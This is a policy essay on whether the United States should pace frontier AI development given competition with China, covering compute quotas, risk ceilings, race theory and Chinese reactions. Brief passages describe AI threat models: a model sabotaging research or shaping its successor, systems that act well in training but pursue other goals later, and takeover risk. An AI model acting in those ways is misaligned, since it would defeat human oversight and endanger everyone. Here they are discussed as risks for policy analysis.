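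Training could resume with a small amount of compute if companies had to reserve minimum shares for other uses. A company might have to devote at least 70 per cent of its compute to outside customers and 25 per cent to safety research. If it owned 100,000 chips, it would have at most 5,000 left for making its models more capable. Auditors inside the company would check the shares, and the government would measure the models' abilities and adjust the percentages if progress was still too fast. Companies would also agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data, because otherwise a company could get a nominal customer to produce training material and send it back.

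Regulators have difficulty telling safety research from capabilities research, since many projects are both. The group would therefore make companies publish the code and results of everything they do with the safety share, apart from approved exceptions. A company that used those chips to improve its products would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Those competitors include Chinese laboratories, which is one reason the group doesn't ask for all American research to become public. Too much openness could also make the safety work less useful, because companies would keep their best methods out of any experiment they had to publish. The group suggests starting with a safety share of about 5 per cent and raising it once the rules work.

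The group's alternative to compute shares is to limit which models companies may use for AI research, perhaps to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a much shorter version of the same rule. The public would get new models before laboratories used them to build the next generation, and any model that would sabotage research or shape its successor in its own interest would get the opportunity later. People who doubt that AI can rapidly improve itself have little reason to object, since the limit would hardly slow research if they are right. But auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

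The most ambitious option is a ceiling on risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work in the coming period leads to an existential catastrophe, and the government would hold each company below a limit, perhaps 1 per cent a month. In the group's illustration, AI takes a year and a half at full speed to go from automating all coding to outperforming top human experts at almost everything. The assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 per cent if companies race and at about 40 per cent under the ceiling, with the United States still ahead of China. If three companies each ran an independent 1 per cent risk every month for 18 months, the total would be

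$$1 - 0.99^{3 \times 18} \approx 0.42$$

or about 42 per cent. The same ceiling kept for 30 months would allow a total of nearly 60 per cent, so a slower transition would need a lower monthly limit. The group admits that even 1 per cent is enormously high. American aviation regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

A risk ceiling has an advantage over compute shares because it rewards a company for choosing a safer design or withdrawing a misbehaving model, as well as for slowing down. But it depends on the judgement of assessors. Companies will pressure them, and a hostile government could use them against a company it disliked. By December the group had concluded that caps on the compute used for AI research were the better method for now.

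The timing of a slowdown also matters, because a month of delay late in AI development is worth more than a month now. Researchers learn more from stronger models, and the risks of haste are greater by then. The group is confident that aggressive pacing should begin once AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median estimates for that date range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start earlier. Waiting saves the country's lead for later, but a government that has never practised pacing may do it badly, or not at all, when it is needed.

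### Why China might not win

The AI Futures Project gives three replies to the objection that China would win. China might do the same, because it also wants AI to be developed safely. If it doesn't, the experience of auditing American laboratories would help the United States set up an international agreement later. If no agreement ever comes, the United States can speed up again before China takes over. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American work halted.

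The third reply best answers the fear of falling behind, because the restraint it proposes is reversible. A company that has rented its chips to customers still owns them and can return them to training. But the government would have to notice in time that China was about to overtake the United States, and the best Chinese models might be secret. It would also have to avoid false alarms, since every impressive Chinese release would give American companies a reason to ask for an end to the restrictions.

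Slowing down at home would also leave Chinese companies with less to distil or steal. The group writes that American laboratories are far from being able to keep out the spies of a determined state, so if the United States races to build superhuman AI, China could get it almost immediately afterwards.

In a hypothetical example, an American laboratory can build such a system in 12 months if it races, and China would need 24 months without stealing it. If Chinese spies copy the model a month after the Americans finish, the American lead is one month. If the laboratory instead takes 18 months and uses the extra time to make theft impossible, China finishes at month 24 and the lead is six months. But if the laboratory had been secure from the start, going slowly would have cut its lead from 12 months to six. The argument for slowing down is therefore strong only if security is weak and companies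 use the delay to improve it.

### Too much given away, or too little time gained

Leavy would probably not accept these replies, because they depend on an American lead and he believes China is already ahead in open-weight models. Bauschard points out that Amodei never defines what it means to lead. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics while the other has more AI in its factories, or better robots. Limiting a slowdown to the size of the lead therefore requires choosing a way to measure it. The AI Futures Project suggests an index of model capabilities, perhaps one that concentrates on dangerous abilities such as automating AI research. That index would suit a government worried about losing control of AI better than one worried about exports.

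Chinese critics see the plan as an attempt to hold their country back. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told Global Times that it was contradictory to ask China to cooperate on pacing while restricting its development. Shultz also thought Amodei was inflaming relations with the country whose help the United States most needs on AI safety, and accused him of implying without evidence that Chinese developers are careless about alignment. Amodei could answer that the two governments can cooperate on some matters while competing on others, and he welcomed the incident hotline that the White House and Beijing agreed to in September. But the measures meant to create time for a slowdown may make China less willing to join it.

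Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far more than any American lead could cover. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show Beijing that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Mowshowitz similarly considers even Anthropic's standard of safety woefully inadequate.

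Much of this disagreement depends on how hard alignment is. If a year or two of careful work would be enough, the American lead, with some help from export controls, might provide nearly all the time needed. If the work needs a decade, Amodei's plan would delay the danger slightly, and only an agreement with China could provide enough time.

A careful company might also have reason to keep going even if the time it gains is too short. RogerDearnaley, another reader in the LessWrong discussion, imagined a developer who sees an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome if it builds advanced AI quickly and a 60 per cent chance if a rival does. If that developer stopped alone, a good outcome would become less likely. The argument depends on the developer's belief that it would do better than its rival, which is hard for it to judge impartially. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public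 when Amodei called for pacing, and Karpf remarked that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale.

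## The case that the race is misdescribed or self-fulfilling

Amodei would let American companies slow down by as much as their lead over China allows, which assumes they have a lead they can measure and use. Several scholars and commentators doubt this, and some doubt that the two countries are racing at all. They also warn that American talk of a race could persuade China to start one.

### What a lead consists of

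Amodei wrote that if Chinese projects took the lead, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard objects that a high score on an AI benchmark doesn't produce a drone. Somebody has to design the aircraft, obtain the minerals, build the factories, train the crews and move the equipment to the war.

Instead of asking who leads, Bauschard would ask whether an advantage helps an attacker or a defender, works outside a benchmark, can be deployed at scale, will defeat the other side's countermeasures, and will outlast the next model release. By these standards, a Chinese system that could attack American infrastructure would be a serious advantage if American systems could neither detect the attack nor recover from it. Anthropic's example of a model that finds unpatched software flaws also meets most of these tests, though the advantage shrinks as defenders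 fix the flaws.

Some people who want to win the race are after a "decisive strategic advantage", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in 2014 for a lead big enough to allow "complete world domination". According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, advocates of racing seldom use the term, but their case assumes that AI could give a superpower such an advantage. If it could, even a month's lead might matter enormously.

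A lead in AI may be worth only what a country does with it. Prasad and Welch point to the American car industry, which helped produce tanks and planes in the Second World War. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI, and predicts that victory will depend on who uses the technology best as frontier models become easier to obtain. On this view, a country that paused training would lose little power, because its factories and armed forces could go on adopting the models it already had.

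Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI might escape human control while assuming that it would obey the Chinese state. This is slightly unfair, because Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI and would threaten democracies even if they kept control. But his argument for an American lead depends heavily on American companies carefully preventing the same failure, as he says they are.

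### Mutually assured deregulation

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, accepts for the sake of argument that the countries are competing, and asks whether dropping safety rules would help either of them. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters hope to win first and regulate later, which makes sense only if three things are true:

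1. A burst of speed produces a lasting lead.
2. Safety rules slow development enough to matter.
3. Arriving first adds more to a country's security than hasty development takes away.

Abiri rejects all three. In January 2024 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 per cent on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on rival answers. By February 2025 the gap was 1.7 per cent. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. The United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and far more private investment ($109 billion against $9.3 billion in 2024). Abiri attributes the convergence to cheaper computation, published models and researchers who take their knowledge to new employers.

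These figures exaggerate how completely the lead disappeared. Once two models score near the top of an exam, the exam can't show much difference between them. American companies also kept building better models, and in late 2026 Amodei still put them as much as 6 to 12 months ahead. They seem to have to keep renewing their lead. For Abiri, such a lead isn't worth permanent risks, whereas Prasad and Welch would take the need to renew it as a reason never to stop.

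On prosperity, Abiri argues that good rules often help companies. Britain's financial regulator lets firms test new products under supervision, which has cut authorisation time by 40 per cent. In America, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in the most recent period. Abiri also cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's weakness in technology mainly on its capital markets and its bankruptcy, immigration and labour rules. This directly answers Cruz, who blamed European regulation.

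Some of this evidence is weak. A survey that Abiri presents as early data on AI rules asked investors about digital assets, a category that includes cryptocurrencies. The drug figures show that a quick review is better than a slow one, but they don't compare either with having no review. Abiri cites Chinese regulators' delay of Baidu's chatbot for about six months as evidence that China has strict rules of its own, but the delay is also an example of a rule slowing a company down. A larger problem is that a pause or a speed limit is meant to slow research, so evidence that well-designed product rules do little harm can't show that a pause would also do little harm.

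Abiri considers security over three periods. In the near term, deregulation removes defences against disinformation, such as labels that record where an image came from. Over the next few years, AI may help more people make biological weapons, and governments need rules that require DNA orders to be screened and models to be tested. In the long term, countries that rush may deploy systems they can't control. Rivals can also steal or copy a model, so the country that builds a dangerous capability first may soon face others that have it.

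Labels and DNA screening would hardly slow frontier research, so a government could adopt both and keep racing. The danger of losing control is a much better argument for restraint, because the research itself creates that danger.

### How the idea of a winner shaped export controls

In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), the technology analyst Paul Triolo traces the winner-takes-all idea through American policy. He starts with compute governance, a proposal from AI safety researchers to control AI development by restricting hardware. At first they worried that anybody might misuse AI. In 2021 and 2022 the concern narrowed to China, which might misuse AI or be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people can.

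Officials in Washington had meanwhile become interested in "choke points", technologies that a rival needs and can't easily replace. Advanced chips suited both purposes. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, linked advanced computing to national security in a speech in autumn 2022, and the government introduced sweeping export controls that October. Triolo thinks the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, played a large part in this. Its former staff promoted the controls from inside the White House and the Commerce Department. In April 2025 the government banned exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier controls.

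According to Triolo, the policy has produced many losers and no winner:

- Chip companies have suffered disruption costing hundreds of billions of dollars, which leaves them less to spend on research.
- China has retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals, so manufacturers elsewhere suffer too.
- Every country loses the chance of global safety rules, which can't work without China.
- Taiwan is in greater danger. If Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, using chips made in Taiwan, it might move against the island when it otherwise would not.

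Nobody will know exactly when a laboratory is about to reach AGI, and Triolo fears that this uncertainty could lead either government to consider attacking the other's data centres. In 2017, Amodei similarly warned that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

Triolo's account of where the controls came from doesn't show that they were a mistake, and part of the case against them is doubtful. Triolo says that the companies building China's best models have little or no connection with its military, but Anthropic reports that the Chinese army already uses DeepSeek models. Triolo also thinks the controls have largely failed to slow China, but Chhabra told senators that access to chips was the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China could close the gap.

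### Three risks of racing to superintelligence

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) share Triolo's fear of war. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, they argue that a country racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could lose to its rival, provoke a war or lose control of its own AI.

At most one country can come first in a race, and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States. An American government that goads China into racing therefore creates a contest that it might lose.

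War becomes more likely because military AI shortens the time leaders have to think in a crisis, and a weak nuclear state might automate its launch decisions. AI capabilities are also harder to count than missiles, so both sides could enter a conflict expecting to win. A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack before that happens. The paper also gives reasons to doubt this. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear power's data centres over research that seems harmless.

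Unlike earlier arms races, an AI race carries the risk that developers will lose control of the systems they build. Training rewards an AI system for what it does but reveals little about why it does it, so a system can behave well in training and pursue other goals later. In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. A race leaves less time to work on alignment, diverts money from it and encourages secrecy. Developers will also disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone.

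This last risk, loss of control, gives both countries a reason to avoid a race. A system that escaped from a Chinese laboratory would endanger Americans too, so each country gains when the other becomes more careful, even if they remain enemies. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which make it harder to use nuclear weapons without authorisation. Rendall and colleagues want countries to share alignment methods in the same way, and one government could start without a treaty. A reader who thinks loss of control very unlikely will find the paper much less persuasive, since governments have often accepted the other two risks.

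### How talk of a race could start one

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, at least judging by its public behaviour. They fear that China might start trying if American officials keep insisting that there is a race. Triolo had already called the race a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Suppose an American official announces that whoever wins the AI race will dominate the world. The official may only want to discourage regulation at home, but Chinese planners can't be sure of that, and American export controls suggest that Washington means it. As a precaution, the planners increase funding for their laboratories and loosen the rules on them. American officials then cite these changes as proof that China was already racing.

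The payoffs introduced earlier (*R* for joint restraint, *T* for advancing alone, *P* for a race and *S* for holding back alone) show when this could happen. If *p* is the probability that the rival will race, and a country prefers joint restraint to advancing alone (*R* > *T*) but would rather race than be left behind (*P* > *S*), it does better to race when

$$p > \frac{R - T}{(R - T) + (P - S)}$$

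In an invented example, *R* is 10, *T* is 8, *P* is 4 and *S* is 0, so the threshold is one third. A government that sees a 20 per cent chance of its rival racing will hold back. If a speech raises that estimate to 50 per cent, the government will race, even though the technology and both countries' interests have not changed. In a prisoner's dilemma, *T* is greater than *R*, and each country races whatever it believes about the other. Talk of a race can therefore create one only between governments that would each hold back if the other did.

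The evidence that this is happening is mixed. Abiri, unlike Rendall and colleagues, thinks Beijing already sacrifices regulation for speed, though the evidence is circumstantial because Beijing deliberates in secret. In July 2023, nine months after the first big export controls, China dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI. That month its ambassador to the United Nations accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony. But in October 2018, four years before the controls, Xi had told officials to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, so the controls may have strengthened an ambition China already had.

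Amodei's essay also angered Chinese state media, even though he was asking American companies to slow down, according to *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. However, such criticism is weak evidence about what Chinese laboratories will do.

In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that runs calculations on chips, and expects AI to write them about as well within a year. Liu keeps working because of a belief that other companies would build the same models anyway, and writes, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." Liu also doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the best AI with everyone, and especially doesn't want Anthropic to control it. This is one person's account, but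 it closely resembles the American argument that somebody else will build the technology anyway.

Liu was describing competition between companies and did not mention a contest between states. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes the American race similarly, as a few firms competing for customers and investors' money. If that competition is the main cause of the race, American rules could slow American companies considerably without any change in China, though the companies could still cite China to argue against the rules.

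### Why a state might race anyway

The strongest reply is that a state can't rely on a rival's good intentions for its security. Intentions can change much faster than a country can build data centres and chip factories. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that China would have a clear path to catching up once its leaders recognised the importance of AGI. On this view, it is little comfort that China may not be racing today. Like Amodei, Aschenbrenner thought that a country could use part of its lead to work on alignment, whereas countries in a close race would feel forced to abandon caution. Anthropic similarly thinks that democracies mainly need to avoid squandering their advantage.

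In the formula, the threshold depends heavily on how bad it is to fall behind. If holding back alone is disastrous, so that *S* is −36 instead of 0, the threshold drops from one third to just under 5 per cent. Hardly any Chinese assurance could reduce an American planner's suspicion that far.

Rendall and colleagues answer that Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China lets the United States approach superintelligence without attacking and Washington uses its lead to work on safety, though the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so. An American monopoly could also help a dictator at home. Bauschard adds that a huge American lead might make Beijing think its chance to act was running out, which would make the period before superintelligence the most dangerous. If a race is also likely to end in loss of control, *P* falls. Once a race is as bad as holding back alone, the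 threshold reaches 1, and no suspicion of China can justify racing.

Some evidence could help settle the disagreement. If China's spending and secrecy rise soon after American announcements, and not on the schedule of its own plans, race talk probably matters. Triolo names another possible sign. The Chinese state commission that approves AI data centres might start steering chips to one or two companies if it came to believe in a race to AGI. Evidence that Chinese laboratories slow down when American ones do would also help. A longer slowdown by all the leading American companies would test this, but Anthropic's six-week delay is too short and too limited to do so.

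The value of a lead is harder to observe in peacetime. Cyber operations may provide the earliest evidence, because a government can use a new model in them within weeks. If a few months' advantage repeatedly lets one country break into systems that the other can't defend, Amodei's fear of a Chinese lead will look well founded. If defenders usually catch up before an attacker can do lasting damage, a short American slowdown would be much less dangerous than he thinks.

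## What China is trying to do with AI

If American laboratories held back, Chinese ones could keep the same pace, speed up or slow down, making the displacement rate zero, positive or negative respectively. Which is most likely depends on what China wants AI for, and the government and the country's best-known laboratories seem to want somewhat different things.

### The official targets

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017, five years before ChatGPT. In August 2025 it issued guidelines for "AI Plus", an initiative to put AI to use throughout the economy. Both documents set targets by date:

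| Date | 2017 plan | AI Plus |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the leading countries; core AI industry worth over 150 billion yuan | |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications; core industry over 400 billion yuan | |
| 2027 | | Over 70 per cent uptake of AI devices and agents |
| 2030 | Be the world's main centre of AI innovation; core industry over 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) | Over 90 per cent uptake |
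| 2035 | | A fully "intelligent" economy and society |

Most of these targets concern the use of AI. The 2017 plan projected that AI-related industries would be worth 10 trillion yuan by 2030, ten times as much as the core industry. AI Plus covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Better models are only one of its eight supporting measures, which also include data, compute and skilled staff. Neither document sets a date for AGI, but the 2017 plan calls for China to lead the world in AI theory and technology, as well as applications, by 2030.

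The State Council gave economic reasons for the plan. China's growth was slowing, its population was ageing, and AI could provide a new source of growth and help with health care and care of the elderly. The Council also described AI as a new focus of international competition, so rivalry was a motive from the beginning. Growth seems to have remained the main motive. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Chinese leaders had signalled concern about AI safety but that their immediate priority was innovation to stimulate the economy.

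China's ageing workforce gives it an economic reason to want AI whatever American laboratories do, which suggests that it would continue AI research even if others held back. This is a weaker reason to want the most capable model in the world, because a hospital or a car factory needs a model that is reliable and cheap, and last year's model may be good enough.

### The fast-follower reading

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* calls the Chinese strategy "fast follow". China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips. Until then it accepts models one or two years behind America's, uses smuggled chips and stolen advances to stop the gap from growing, and tries to win on applications. If the better American model answers questions in a data centre while a weaker Chinese one runs robots, drones and missile targeting, China could still have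 the advantage. On this reading, Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence, because a lag of a year or two would terrify them if they did.

That inference is weak, because a government that can't get enough chips may have to accept a lag whatever it believes. The account also comes mostly from private conversations, which makes it hard to check.

There is more public evidence in testimony to a House committee in April 2026 by Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution. Chan said that Chinese policymakers were not aiming at AGI and wanted a general-purpose technology to improve many industries and services. Their efforts went into making models efficient, getting people to use them, and building AI into physical things:

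- The robot maker Unitree produced more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and the carmakers Xiaomi and NIO are trying out humanoids on their assembly lines.
- Local governments have helped to set up laboratories where people operate robots to generate training data.
- AI for robots and other machines is a key target of a new state venture capital fund worth $138 billion.
- Chinese companies publish their models' weights, which has won them users abroad. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

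Chan attributes this pattern to Beijing's priorities and to Chinese laboratories' lack of compute and money. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. If priorities are the main cause, China has little reason to take the lead when Americans give it up. If scarcity is the main cause, Chinese laboratories would like to lead but lack the means, and an American pause would bring the lead within their reach.

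How China would respond to an American slowdown depends on its goal. Suppose Chinese models stay 12 months behind American ones, and American progress then halves. If the Chinese government only wanted to keep the gap at 12 months, it could halve its own effort. If it were working towards domestic targets, it would have no reason to change anything. If it wanted to lead, it might spend more, because taking the lead would now cost less.

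The fast-follower reading is the best argument that China would ease off, but it is not conclusive, because a country can tolerate a lag without wanting one. If the gap began to close without extra spending, Chinese officials would presumably be pleased and leave their budgets unchanged.

### Laboratories that want to lead

Astral Codex Ten makes an exception for Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek. In a 2024 interview, Liang said that the company's goal was AGI and that Chinese AI could not remain a follower forever. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in September 2025 and called superintelligence the ultimate goal. Chan acknowledges that both companies talk this way but thinks they are not typical of the industry. However, they are two of China's strongest developers, and frontier research needs only a few strong developers.

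Chinese companies are also building very large models. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters, which the company says is more than any other open-source model, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion (Fortune, 2026). A company interested only in cheap applications would be unlikely to build models this large. Parameter counts somewhat overstate the effort, though, because Chinese developers often use designs that activate only part of a model for each piece of text.

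State spending is harder to interpret. In its five-year plan to 2030, the government prioritizes AI and promises "extraordinary measures" to get around American export controls, especially in semiconductors. Chips can train frontier models or run factory robots, so a government that wants more of them could be planning either.

Chan notes that China's armed forces and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence. Some uses don't require the best model in the world, such as steering a swarm of drones, which the army already does with DeepSeek's models. Others may well require it, such as finding unknown flaws in an enemy's software, which Claude Mythos Preview clearly demonstrated to Chinese officers. If the army took that demonstration seriously, it would want frontier models even if the economic planners did not.

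The claim that China is not pursuing AGI is probably right about the government's published priorities but wrong about some of the country's leading companies. Those companies can pursue AGI even if the government doesn't believe in it, as long as it lets them.

### What Chinese rules restrain

The Chinese government already restrains AI, in some ways more strictly than the US government does. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could sway opinion or mobilise people. It must also keep the output in line with "core socialist values" and, since September 2025, label AI-generated content.

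The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. They don't cover research or models that a company uses only internally, and they don't limit training compute. A Chinese laboratory could build a model far beyond today's best and use it to design a successor without violating the measures. Amodei's proposed law has nearly the opposite emphasis, since it would apply as soon as a company began training a frontier model or using one internally.

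This difference exists because the regulators are worried about what chatbots tell Chinese citizens, and a review before release is enough to control that. Still, the rules show that the Chinese government will impose some commercial cost on its companies for the sake of control, and that it has an agency used to reviewing their models.

The measures that address dangerous capabilities are mostly voluntary. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. Their commitments included testing their models for dangers, but by Anthropic's count few of the leading laboratories had published any results. In September 2026 the government released an updated framework on AI risks (The News International, *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026). Earlier versions discussed loss of human control but were guidance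 without legal force.

China also has a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Carnegie Endowment judged that the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions. Carnegie also expected the association's safety work to conflict at times with the drive for growth.

### What Xi and other leaders have said about control

Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026), he called for stronger awareness of risk and for ensuring that AI is "secure and controllable". This phrase could mean that people must be able to control AI systems, which is what American advocates of pacing want. But Chinese officials have long used the same words for technology that doesn't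 depend on foreign suppliers, and the phrase could also mean control by the state.

The rest of the speech was about spreading AI. Xi put openness and innovation before risk in a list of four observations, and promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars over five years. The day before, 29 countries had signed up as founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Xi evidently wants to pursue safety alongside rapid development, and gave no sign of wanting to slow that development.

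Other statements come closer to the American concern. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, collected examples in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). One calls for mankind to have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang asked for a global governance framework "as soon as possible". The head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. MIRI is looking for encouraging signs and naturally finds them. The speakers are senior and had no need to raise the subject, but none of their remarks commits China to slowing down.

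### How China answered the American proposals

Chinese scholars had worked out most of their objections before Amodei's September essay. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, which suggested that leading laboratories in several countries slow down or pause together if each could verify that the others were complying. Five researchers replied in Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). They pointed out that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a share sale three days before publishing the report and released its powerful Fable 5 model five days after. They also cited a press report that Anthropic's engineers were helping the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, design offensive cyber operations.

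The Fudan researchers argued more generally that no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities voluntarily, so a pause agreed among companies ignores how states compete. American opponents of restraint say the same about China. However, the researchers were objecting to a pause without government backing, and their argument is weaker against one that both governments would enforce.

The "Cold War" charge came from a state-run newspaper, not a ministry. In a September editorial, Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) quotes a further warning from the editorial that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". Global Times apparently accepts that the danger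 exists, and blames American policy for making it worse.

The Foreign Ministry was milder. Asked about the essay, its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that all parties should work together and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance (ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026)). Reports of the Commerce Ministry's reaction conflict. Stan wrote that the ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". According to the Associated Press story that ABC News carried, the ministry was responding to a separate American accusation, that Chinese companies had distilled American models.

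Academics who spoke to Global Times mostly questioned Amodei's motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Anthropic wanted protection from cheaper Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that describing AI as decisive for civilisation turns an ordinary company into "strategic infrastructure" and raises its valuation. Liu added that people should take the long-term risks seriously. A few days later, Global Times' own investigation, *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), also acknowledged legitimate safety concerns but concluded that the American executives were trying to keep their market dominance.

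Chinese technologists were angrier. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher who wrote about having to join the arms race, compared letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI to letting Hitler get the atomic bomb first. Most online commenters supported the post, and several prominent outlets, one of them state-owned, covered it sympathetically. Zhang attributes part of the hostility to disbelief. Analysts in Beijing study balance sheets and polls to explain why Americans act as they do, and they find it hard to believe that Amodei means what he writes. After hearing Amodei's reasoning about democracy and AI, one Chinese acquaintance of Zhang's asked whether there was really nothing else to it.

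Members of China's research establishment replied to the November essays at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. Gao Wen, who directs Shenzhen's Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not a handful of company chiefs. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, repeated these remarks from the South China Morning Post, and Kanchwala (2026), in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, also reported the rejection. The state news agency's report on the forum, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (谢, 2026), was more diplomatic, quoting calls for clear laws and closer cooperation between universities without mentioning the dispute.

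Gao and Gong rejected a slowdown, but they would accept significant rules. Gao would restrict systems that can exceed their design limits or change their own objectives, a category that overlaps with the self-improving AI that Amodei wants to slow. Gong wants to treat AI safety like civil aviation, where a manufacturer can't sell an airliner until a regulator has certified the design. Applied literally to frontier models, that requirement would be stricter than much of what Amodei has proposed.

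Xue Lan, who directs Tsinghua's institute for AI governance and moderated the panel, raised a difficulty for Gao's approach by warning that developers might not know in advance when a model would cross the boundaries they had set for it. If so, regulators can't restrict only the dangerous systems, because nobody can identify them beforehand. This is one of the better arguments for slowing AI development in general, though Xue did not draw that conclusion.

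### Carry on, speed up or ease off

Of the ways China might respond to restraint elsewhere, continuing its AI research has the most evidence behind it. China set its targets for 2030 long before anyone proposed an American pause, its economic reasons for developing AI are unrelated to American laboratories, and prominent advisers say openly that development comes first. The case is about as strong as a forecast of this kind can be for applications and robotics, but it is weaker for frontier models, because the official plans contain little about them and the companies that care most about them depend on scarce chips and, to some extent, on American work.

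The evidence that China would speed up comes from its reaction to American trade restrictions rather than to an American slowdown. Chan says that Chinese officials made self-sufficiency in chips a much higher priority after Washington restricted Huawei's suppliers and later limited exports of AI chips. An American decision to train fewer models would not directly withhold anything China needs, as those measures did, so China might not react in the same way. But Amodei's plan combines a slowdown with tighter export controls, and the controls could easily provoke more Chinese spending even if the slowdown did not. Qi quotes Chinese experts who already think that containing China is the aim of both the Americans who want to slow down and those who don't.

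Astral Codex Ten suggests that Chinese officials who care about AI safety would have more room to act if the United States took it seriously. The remarks from Xue and the head of State Security suggest that such officials exist. In the months after three of the best-known American AI executives called for a slowdown, no Chinese official is known to have offered one in return. This is only weak evidence against the suggestion, because Trump rejected the idea within days and Beijing never had an American slowdown to respond to. It was responding to an essay by a company's chief executive that came with demands for export controls.

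Among the reasons for the rejection, suspicion of Anthropic's motives and anger at export controls might fade if the US government imposed the same limits on all American companies and relaxed the controls, but China's priority on development would remain. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said Beijing's question is that if the United States wants help with safety while restricting China's access to compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

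Chinese AI research is therefore fairly certain to continue during a one-sided American slowdown, but much less certain to advance the frontier at the same pace. Nearly all the evidence is about plans and statements, which could change quickly. The Communist Party's leaders have held back AI products that threatened their control of information. If they came to think that a powerful model might threaten their control of the country, they would have their own reason to stop its training.

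## How fast China would catch up if American research slowed

If Chinese research continues during an American slowdown, the American lead limits how long the slowdown can last. Testers can measure the raw lead, which is how many months ago American laboratories had the capability that Chinese ones have now. But a government considering a halt needs to know the catch-up time, which is how long Chinese laboratories would take to draw level if American ones stopped, and nobody can observe that while American laboratories keep going. Estimating the catch-up time from the raw lead requires knowing how much of China's progress comes from American work.

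### How far behind Chinese models are

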